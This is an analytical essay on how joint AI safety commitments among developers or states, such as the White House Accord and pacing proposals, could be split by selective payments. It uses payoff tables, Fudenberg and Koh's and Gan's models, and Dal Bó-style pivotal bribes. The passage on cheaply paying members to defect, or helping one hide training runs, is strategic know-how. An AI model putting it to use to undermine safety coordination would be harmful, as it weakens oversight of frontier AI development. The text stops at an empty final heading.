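# Splitting Joint AI Safety Commitments with Selective Benefits

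## Joint AI safety commitments and what it means to split one

A joint safety commitment is a promise by several AI developers or states to limit, test or slow their AI work. It can be a voluntary pledge or a binding rule. These developers or states form a coalition, which lasts only as long as its members prefer staying to leaving. Someone who wants to end the commitment can therefore focus on one member instead of the whole group. Scholars of international relations call this a wedge strategy, which means a policy of preventing, weakening or breaking up a coalition by treating its members differently. The same strategy works on a price cartel or a reckless bloc as well as on a useful safety pledge.

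In a hypothetical example, three equal developers, A, B and C, promise not to train any model above an agreed size until an outside evaluator has approved their safeguards. Staying in is worth $10 billion to B, because customers trust the arrangement and A and C are holding back too. Leaving alone would be worth $8 billion, so B stays. Then a government that wants faster progress offers B early delivery of scarce chips, worth $3 billion, if B resumes training. Leaving is now worth $11 billion, so B leaves.

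The government in this example is the divider, the party that tries to detach a member, and B is the target. The chips are a selective benefit (or side-payment): something of value that one member gets and the others do not. They change B's choice only because they come with a condition. If the government had given B the chips unconditionally, staying would have been worth 13 and leaving 11, so B would have kept its promise and had a larger data centre.

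### Four ways to lose a member

Coalitions lose members for other reasons too, and from outside the results can look alike. The same invented numbers separate them.

| What happens | Value to B of staying | Value to B of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 8 | B stays and complies |
| A divider pays B to leave | 10 | 11 | B leaves, better off than before |
| Leaving becomes profitable by itself | 10 | 12 | B leaves and nobody pays |
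| A divider threatens B with a loss of 3 if it stays | 7 | 8 | B leaves, worse off than before |
| B finds that it can cheat unseen | 11 | 8 | B stays in name and stops complying |

B's departure is a split by selective benefit only if B would have stayed without the offer. Accepting chips isn't enough to show this, since a developer that was leaving anyway would accept them too.

A payment leaves B better off than it was before the divider appeared (11 against 10), while a threat leaves it worse off (8 against 10). The comparison is harder to make when the divider already supplies something B depends on. Refusing to renew a contract might be a threat, or it might be a benefit the divider is reserving for someone else, which is one reason the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic needs separate treatment.

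Quiet non-compliance does not require a divider. B keeps its name on the document but drops the promise, and the other members may go on honouring it.

### The White House Accord

As of December 2026, one agreement among the leading American companies clearly fits the definition of a shared safety commitment. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the Accord's heading as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

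Each company took on four duties, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
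- to give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- to have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet and work out common standards, but they have made little progress so far. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two signatories could comply while doing rather different things.

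The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning the steps into law later. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before. None of the four duties caps the size of a training run or delays a release. A signatory that left would avoid an audit and some committee meetings, so a divider who offered it scarce chips to leave would gain very little. Each company's duties are also independent of the others' compliance, so if Meta left, for example, Google's obligations would stay the same.

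On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. CNA reported no consequence for missing a deadline. Still, the deadlines make a breach of the Accord easier to see, because without them a company that had done nothing could say it planned to act later.

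The government signed the Accord and oversees it, but it also controls export licences and federal contracts, the sort of benefits a divider would offer.

### The pacing proposals

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is more demanding than audits and requires a sacrifice from the developer.

The idea gained many public supporters inside the industry in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They said this was needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and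 Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They did not promise to slow down, and their signatures do not bind their employers. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the request into a plan on 12 September. Pacing, as he defines it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

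- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support; pacing has already drawn an antitrust suit.
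- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The replies came within nine hours, according to the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Berkowitz concluded that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, but wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" means. Only Altman made a commitment in his reply. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also take embedded evaluators, and that Altman said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption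 before addressing safety.

How well the two companies have kept that undertaking is in dispute. The newsletter thezvi argues that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, in order to protect intellectual property. If this one commentator is right, it is a mild case of staying in a commitment in name while falling short in practice, and it happened without a divider.

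On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing. He described Anthropic's accompanying steps as "voluntary and unilateral". The main step delays pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before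 using a newly trained model for research on greater capabilities, though smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

It is hard to tell from outside how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors expected the delay to hurt the company.

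A few hours after Amodei's statement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. To measure the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The company also describes the difficulty of acting alone. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on an agreement among labs, while Amodei relies on law, and OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach.

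The Accord is a joint promise, while the pacing texts are separate statements on the same subject. The employees made a request, Musk and Hassabis gave endorsements, and Anthropic and OpenAI each announced their own measures. Both companies also want agreed limits on speed, but these were still proposals at the end of November. The two companies' pledges on embedded evaluators come closest to a shared pacing commitment, though neither company made its pledge conditional on the other's.

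Strictly speaking, nobody can split a set of parallel statements, because the companies owe one another nothing. A divider could still pay one company to reverse its policy and hope that the others follow. If a pledge applies only when every rival does the same, however, one refusal voids it, so a divider would need to win over only one company. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, had this condition, according to Tech Trenches.

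Joint commitments between states offer less to split. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline does not slow AI development.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Some critics think that a pacing coalition would deserve to be split. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", answered the September essay with a post reprinted in full in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like, and that they should stop pretending antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". If they would slow down only in exchange for their preferred regulation, he argued, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning the use of public rules to protect a leading firm from its competitors. Sacks had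 made the same charge in October 2025, after Anthropic supported a Californian transparency law. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied then that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the economic argument that audits are a fixed cost, roughly the same for small and large firms, so large firms can absorb it and startups cannot. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also describes a conflict of interest. METR, the evaluator that Amodei names as an example, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

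Clark's thresholds address part of this, since a startup below the line would pay nothing, though a firm just above it would bear the full cost. On liability, Amodei largely concedes his critics' point, writing in his November essay that regulation should not weaken existing tort law. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and the economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, observes that real capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, while this argument is taking place in public. But their sincerity would not settle much, because sincere people can still propose rules that happen to shelter their own company.

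Sacks's claim that the leading companies can slow down without permission is better supported. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September pause show that they can do so for weeks, but not that a company could do so for a year while its rivals carried on.

The dispute matters to anyone trying to split the commitment because it affects how much they must offer members to leave. If pacing keeps competitors out, members earn money from it, and an offer has to exceed that income. A smaller offer will be enough if pacing mostly costs members sales.

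### No documented case of a paid departure

None of these accounts, from the White House's statement to the most hostile commentary, describes anyone paying a company to leave the Accord or to drop its support for pacing. None reports an unpaid withdrawal either, and all six signatories were represented at the meeting of 3 December. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a private offer might never reach the press and the Accord was then barely two months old, with its first deadlines still ahead. But there is no observed price at which an AI developer has sold its place in a safety commitment, so any estimate has to come from reasoning about incentives and from the record of other coalitions, such as military alliances and price cartels.

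## Working out what a member would need to be paid to leave

In the first example, B's place in the coalition was worth $10 billion and leaving was worth $8 billion, so B would leave for any benefit above $2 billion. That $2 billion, the value of staying minus the value of leaving, is B's reservation price. The example took the $8 billion as given, but in practice it is the hardest figure to estimate, because B's earnings outside the commitment depend on what A and C do after B leaves.

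The payoffs below take the other members into account. Like the earlier payoffs, they are invented. Each is the amount, in billions of dollars, that one developer earns over the whole period of the commitment.

| Who has left | Each developer that left | Each developer that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| One | 115 | 80 |
| Two | 90 | 60 |
| All three | 70 | – |

Each developer is better off if all keep the commitment, earning 100, than if all abandon it, earning 70. But if A and C never react to what B does, B always earns more by leaving: 115 rather than 100 if both are still in, 90 rather than 80 if one has left, and 70 rather than 60 if both have left. B's reservation price is then negative, so a divider would not have to pay B to leave. The commitment holds only because members expect that others might react if they leave.

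Now suppose that A and C follow B out immediately. B earns 70 instead of 115, and its price becomes 100 − 70 = 30. Real rivals need time to notice, decide and restart their training runs, so B gets a head start. If the head start lasts for a share f of the period, B earns at the rate of 115 during that share and 70 during the rest:

Value of leaving = 115f + 70(1 − f) = 70 + 45f

Reservation price = 100 − (70 + 45f) = 30 − 45f

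B's price is $21 billion when the others take a fifth of the period to follow (f = 0.2) and $7.5 billion when they take half. At two thirds, the price reaches zero and B would leave without being paid. Each extra tenth of the period lowers the price by $4.5 billion, so a divider may find it cheaper to help B hide its training runs than to pay B more.

The share f has to measure value, and calendar time can be a poor proxy for value. If the first developer to reach some capability wins most of the customers, a three-month head start in a five-year commitment could account for a large part of what B stands to earn.

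### Whether the others would follow

The formula assumes that B is certain A and C will follow. If B thinks they will follow only with probability q, the price becomes 45q(1 − f) − 15. With the same head start of 0.2, the price is 21 if B is certain they will follow and 3 if B thinks the probability is 50%. If B thinks the probability is below about 42%, it will leave without being paid.

B has some reason to doubt that A and C would stay if it left. They would earn 80 each by staying, but if they act separately, each would rather leave too. The first to leave would get 90, and the other would then leave as well, because it would get 70 instead of 60. Both would end up with 70, which is worse than if they had both stayed. Two developers that trusted each other might foresee this and stay, and B would keep its 115. A close bond between the remaining members can therefore reduce the payment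 needed to get the third to leave, unless they have also committed to respond at their own expense.

The other two might also forgive B. All three get 100 under the commitment and 70 in a race, so after a period of racing they all have a reason to restore the commitment. Compared with staying, B gains 15 during its head start and loses 30 during the race. If the commitment then resumes, B loses by leaving only if the race lasts more than half as long as the head start. The sooner B expects the commitment to be restored, the less it would need to be paid to leave.

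### Two older tests of stability

Economists studied the same problem in price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and cut their output, which raises the market price. The firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at that higher price, so an outsider always earns more than a member. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's observation that the promoter of a merger gets every encouragement from other firms except their participation.

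It looks as if every member should leave. But a member that leaves also brings the price down, and it may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. The test therefore has two parts:

- A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, counting the fall in price that its departure causes.
- It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, counting the rise in price that its arrival causes.

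d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of firms some cartel always passes both parts. Start with a cartel of one and add a firm whenever an outsider would gain by joining. A firm that gained by joining would lose by going back, so each enlarged cartel is internally stable. The firms eventually run out or stop wanting to join, and the cartel at that point is stable. With a continuum of infinitesimally small firms the proof fails, because no single departure moves the price.

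In their worked example, only a cartel of exactly three firms is stable, however many other firms are in the industry. They do not calculate a member's reservation price, but it can be calculated from their assumptions about demand and cost. If there are four firms and each would earn 100 without a cartel, a member of the three-firm cartel earns about 116 and would earn about 114 if it left. The stability test requires only that the reservation price is not below zero, so this cartel passes even though a payment of roughly 2% of a member's profit would break it.

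The three AI developers fail even the internal stability test, because a member gains by leaving a coalition of any size. The payoffs from staying and leaving are 100 and 115 in a coalition of three, 80 and 90 in a coalition of two, and 60 and 70 for a single restrained developer. In the cartel, the change in price automatically penalizes a member that leaves, but these developers must rely on each other to react. The test also covers only one departure at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a divider approaches two members together.

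International treaties have the same weakness, since no outside authority can enforce them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models environmental treaties in two ways. The first model determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories together. The second treats the treaty as an infinitely repeated game and deals with the problem of forgiveness by allowing only punishments that the countries would not agree to call off when the time came. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can do little better than no treaty. Later work in this tradition mostly agrees, unless the model allows side-payments or links the treaty to another issue.

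Barrett's result applies less to the pacing proposals than to a treaty open to every state, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. His punishments are still the right standard for judging a coalition's threats, because B should ignore any threat that A and C would rather not carry out.

### Fudenberg and Koh on racing and pacing

A developer that speeds up AI development can endanger itself, so a safety commitment has something like the cartel's automatic penalty. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that share this danger. The model has three main parts.

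At every moment each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β.

The **safety threshold** is the capability level that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

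There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Pacing means advancing with the threshold at speed g. Because the hazard can rise as a race continues, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the changing hazard. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

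| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Implied price of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Negative, even if the rival follows at once |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | Positive if the rival follows quickly |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both | Positive, even if the rival never follows |

The last column is an inference, since the model has no divider. The cutoffs make sense if we compare the extra danger of racing with the extra profit. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If its rival races too, the extra speed raises profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress takes away some of the gain. If the rival keeps pacing, the racer gets the full (1 − g)α. If the extra danger outweighs even this larger gain, the firm doesn't want to race, whatever its rival does.

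The middle case resembles A, B and C. In a numerical example from the paper, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither slows down alone, because a firm that does so against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away.

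A threat can hold both firms to pacing. Each paces as long as both always have, and races forever after either departs. If the hazard's ceiling is no higher than the upper cutoff, the threat works exactly when both firms value pacing at least as much as racing. The same threat gave B a price of 30 when A and C followed at once.

#### The hidden lag

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only an older one. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore gains ground for the whole lag, while its rival still paces. By the time the rival sees this and races too, the first firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. The rival can match its speed but cannot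 close the gap, so the firm that left earns more for as long as both survive.

A longer lag therefore makes leaving more attractive. If the effective hazard is too low for pacing to be worthwhile, pacing fails at any lag. If the hazard is high enough for that but does not exceed the upper cutoff, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. Above the upper cutoff, it holds at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of pacing with the value of racing against a rival that takes the length of the lag to respond. The difference between these is a reservation price. Their formulas, with the profit figures above, their discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, give the following prices as a share of what the firm earns by pacing:

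| Lag, in the model's time units | Reservation price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 3% |
| 0.61 | 0 |

These percentages can't be applied to a real company, because the time units and profit figures are arbitrary. But the pattern matches 30 − 45f, and here it comes from the firms' own profits and risks instead of an assumed table. The model also shows a second use for embedded evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside team that tracks internal research, such as METR, could shorten or remove the lag. That would raise the amount every member would need to be paid to leave, as long as the evaluators can tell the other members what they find.

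Some of the model's assumptions lower the price and others raise it. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. But the model's firms know the hazard. A real developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will act as if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, and will want less money to leave than a worried one, or none. With only two firms, any departure also ends the joint pacing. In a larger coalition, whether a departure ends it depends on the participation threshold, the number of members that must take part for the commitment to bind.

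### Gan on the contest for leadership

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how strong the temptation to race is and where it comes from. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research and keep to it throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

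| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule would maximise the labs' joint value, so the gap between 18 and 69 months measures how far competition moves them from what they would choose together. Gan attributes this gap to the contest for leadership and to each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, since the other two labs bear the rest.

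The share of the damage that Gan attributes to each cause depends on the order in which he removes them. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39%, and the average is 65%. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as if every private reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. The claim that the contest is the main cause therefore depends on a high estimate of the danger.

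All of these numbers rest on scenario assumptions rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they do. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, or catastrophe risks below about 12%, no strength of contest makes them spend half.

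#### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one lab to a slower pace and lets the other two respond. If that lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Milder cuts achieve only a slightly larger fraction of what a common rule would. A lab that cuts its share to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

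This affects what the coalition is worth after a member leaves. A and C can't preserve most of the safety benefit by continuing without B, so they have less reason to stay, and B has more reason to expect them to leave too.

#### The price in Gan's model

Gan does not calculate a payoff for leaving either, but the paper's payoff formula and rounded results are enough to estimate one. On a scale where a lab's value under the common rule is 100, a lab that returns to spending 50% on research while the other two keep the rule gets about 141, and the other two get about 34 each. If all three race, each gets about 30. The leaver's reservation price is therefore about −41 if the others keep the rule and about 70 if they race too. The invented payoffs gave −15 and 30, so Gan's scenario has the same structure with larger gains and losses.

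The common rule in that calculation nearly stops capability research, which is far more than Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed. Gan also considers the best rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. Under it, the labs spend 7.7% on research and take 30 months, with a 47% risk of catastrophe. If a lab's value under this milder rule is 100, a lab that breaks the rule on its own gets about 106, and each lab gets about 49 if all race. As a share of what the commitment is worth to a member, the gain from leaving alone falls from 41% to about 6%, because the leaver gains only a year on its rivals. The payment needed to leave when everyone reacts also falls, from about 70% to about 51%. So when rivals are slow to react, a modest commitment can be harder to split relative to its value, though it also prevents less harm.

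Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can, mostly because the two games have different rules. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond if a rival speeds up halfway through. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Which model better fits a real commitment depends largely on monitoring, which Gan treats in a separate paper.

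In Gan's model, commitments also appear harder to sustain when they include more labs. Before accepting another month of delay, each lab requires the hazard to fall by at least 5.0% a month if there are two labs, 8.3% if there are three, and 10.6% if there are four. The requirement rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

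A commitment can also stop binding a member without any divider, when competition lowers that member's reservation price to zero. Something close to this happened at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, the policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

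Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

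In the invented payoffs, a developer that keeps an unconditional pledge while both rivals race earns 60 when it could earn 70, so it would have to be paid to stay. Anthropic was not yet in that position, and the policy says that the situation it describes had not arisen. The company changed its pledge because it expected that leaving would become worth more to it than staying.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to make a convincing public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the higher-level safeguards alone. For the last, it cited a RAND report that described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". When a member is unable to comply rather than unwilling, a counter-offer of money will not solve the problem unless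 the money buys the missing capability.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay development to match its competitors' level of protection if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk. Neither promise requires Anthropic to hold back while its rivals pull ahead, which is when restraint hurts a developer most.

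Williams and Freund of the AI governance research group GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was already weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and its second let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Instead of starting with strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, Anthropic now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any protection already in force, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

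If they were right, the wording of the pledge was a poor guide to what Anthropic would need to be paid to leave it. A divider that offered enough to compensate for a long pause would have overpaid, because the company was probably never going to accept such a pause. Estimates of what a member loses by staying in a commitment should likewise count only the losses from restraint the member would really have exercised.

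They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Fear of this kind of reaction holds a coalition together, but if a member leaves anyway, the reaction breaks up the coalition.

None of these accounts mentions a side-payment, and since Anthropic had made the pledge alone, there was no coalition to split. The new promises are easier to undermine from outside. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under the February wording, the promise to match careful rivals applies only if every rival is careful, so a divider could release Anthropic from it by paying one rival to be less careful.

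## Choosing whom to approach and what breaking the commitment costs

Each departure makes the commitment less valuable to the remaining members, so a member that expects the others to leave may accept almost any benefit, however small, to leave too. A divider therefore does not have to offer every member as much as it would demand if the others stayed, and the total it offers can be far smaller than the harm members suffer when the commitment breaks.

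Suppose A, B and C each get $100 billion if the commitment survives and $70 billion if it collapses. Suppose also, for simplicity, that leaving gives no head start, so a developer that leaves still gets $100 billion if the commitment survives. If it collapses, the three lose $90 billion in total.

The cost of killing it depends first on the participation threshold:

- If all three must stay, one departure is enough. B compares 100 with 70, so B's departure costs just over 30.
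- If two of the three are enough, the divider needs two departures. It can guarantee a break by offering A and B just over 30 each, or just over 60 in total. Each will then leave even if it expects its own departure to be the one that kills the commitment.
- If the commitment binds as long as even one member keeps it, the divider has to buy all three, for just over 90.

These are plain offers, which pay a member for leaving whatever the others do.

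### Paying in full only for a decisive departure

A more complicated offer is much cheaper. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) considers an outsider who wants a committee to approve a proposal that every member dislikes. The outsider promises each member a trivial sum for voting yes, and full compensation only if that member's vote decides the result.

Applied to the developers, with two of the three needed to keep the commitment in force, the divider promises each of them 31 if its departure was pivotal and 1 otherwise. A departure is pivotal when exactly one other member also leaves. B's payoffs are:

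| How many of A and C leave | B stays | B leaves | What happens if B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 101 | The commitment survives and B collects 1 |
| One | 100 | 101 | B's departure kills the commitment, so B has 70 plus 31 |
| Both | 70 | 71 | The commitment was dead anyway, so B has 70 plus 1 |

B gains 1 by leaving in every row, so it doesn't need to guess what A and C will do. A and C face the same payoffs, so all three leave. No single departure is pivotal, because the commitment would have collapsed even if any one of them had stayed. Each developer therefore receives 1, and the divider pays 3. Even after these payments, the developers are worse off by 87 in total.

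The divider would go ahead for any gain above 3, so breaking the commitment can cause losses far larger than that gain. Dal Bó shows that such a net loss would not occur if a single person with the same preferences held all the votes, because the outsider would then have to compensate that person in full.

The members must still believe that the divider can pay the 62 it would owe if exactly two of them left. If B expects one other departure and thinks the divider would default on that payment, B will stay. The expected cost may also be higher than 3. If each departure has a 5% chance of falling through, perhaps because a board overrules its chief executive, there is a 14% chance that exactly two developers leave, and the expected cost is about 11.

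The same method works if all three must stay, with a pivotal departure now meaning that nobody else leaves.

| Members that must stay | Cost with plain offers | Cost with pivotal offers | Most the divider could owe under pivotal offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 | 3 | 31 |
| Two | 62 | 3 | 62 |
| One | 93 | 93 | 93 |

In the last row, the divider needs every departure, so each one is pivotal and pivotal offers save nothing. Dal Bó's result likewise holds for every voting rule except unanimity.

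The saving also disappears if the divider needs two members to leave and one member will not leave at any price. If C is that member, A and B must both leave, so both are pivotal and the cost rises from 3 to 62. A divider that needs two departures therefore benefits from having a third member it could pay to leave, even if it never pays that member much.

In the published version of his paper, Dal Bó (2007) describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. Without it, the divider must again pay just over 60. The divider would have the same problem with most existing AI commitments, since they don't define what counts as a decisive departure. The White House Accord has no participation threshold, so if Meta and xAI left, nobody could say whether it had ended or which departure had ended it.

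### How one departure lowers the next price

Economists call this kind of problem contracting with externalities: one party, the principal, offers separate contracts to several agents, and each agent is affected by the contracts that the others accept. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, sets out a general model. To win an agent's acceptance, the principal has to leave it at least as well off as it would be if it refused while everyone else accepted:

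Smallest payment = value of refusing alone − value of accepting, before payment

If B alone refuses, it gets 70, because A and C have left and the commitment has ended. B also gets 70 from accepting, before the payment, so its price is zero. If each acceptance hurts those who refuse, the principal has a reason to sign up more agents than is best for everyone together, because each extra contract makes refusing less attractive to the rest. Segal finds this pattern in exclusive supply contracts and in takeovers by a raider who would reduce the company's value.

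The price of zero relies on the agents settling on the principal's preferred outcome. Suppose the divider offers each developer a plain payment of 1. B leaves if it expects both of the others to leave, but stays if it expects only one to. There are then two stable outcomes in which each developer makes a definite choice. Either all three leave, or one takes the money while the other two keep the commitment in force. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what changes if the principal cannot steer agents to its preferred outcome, or cannot offer them different terms. The effects depend on whether agents become more or less eager to accept as others accept. In the two-of-three commitment, one departure makes the next less attractive, because a second would end the commitment, but a second departure makes the third more attractive.

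#### Exclusive contracts

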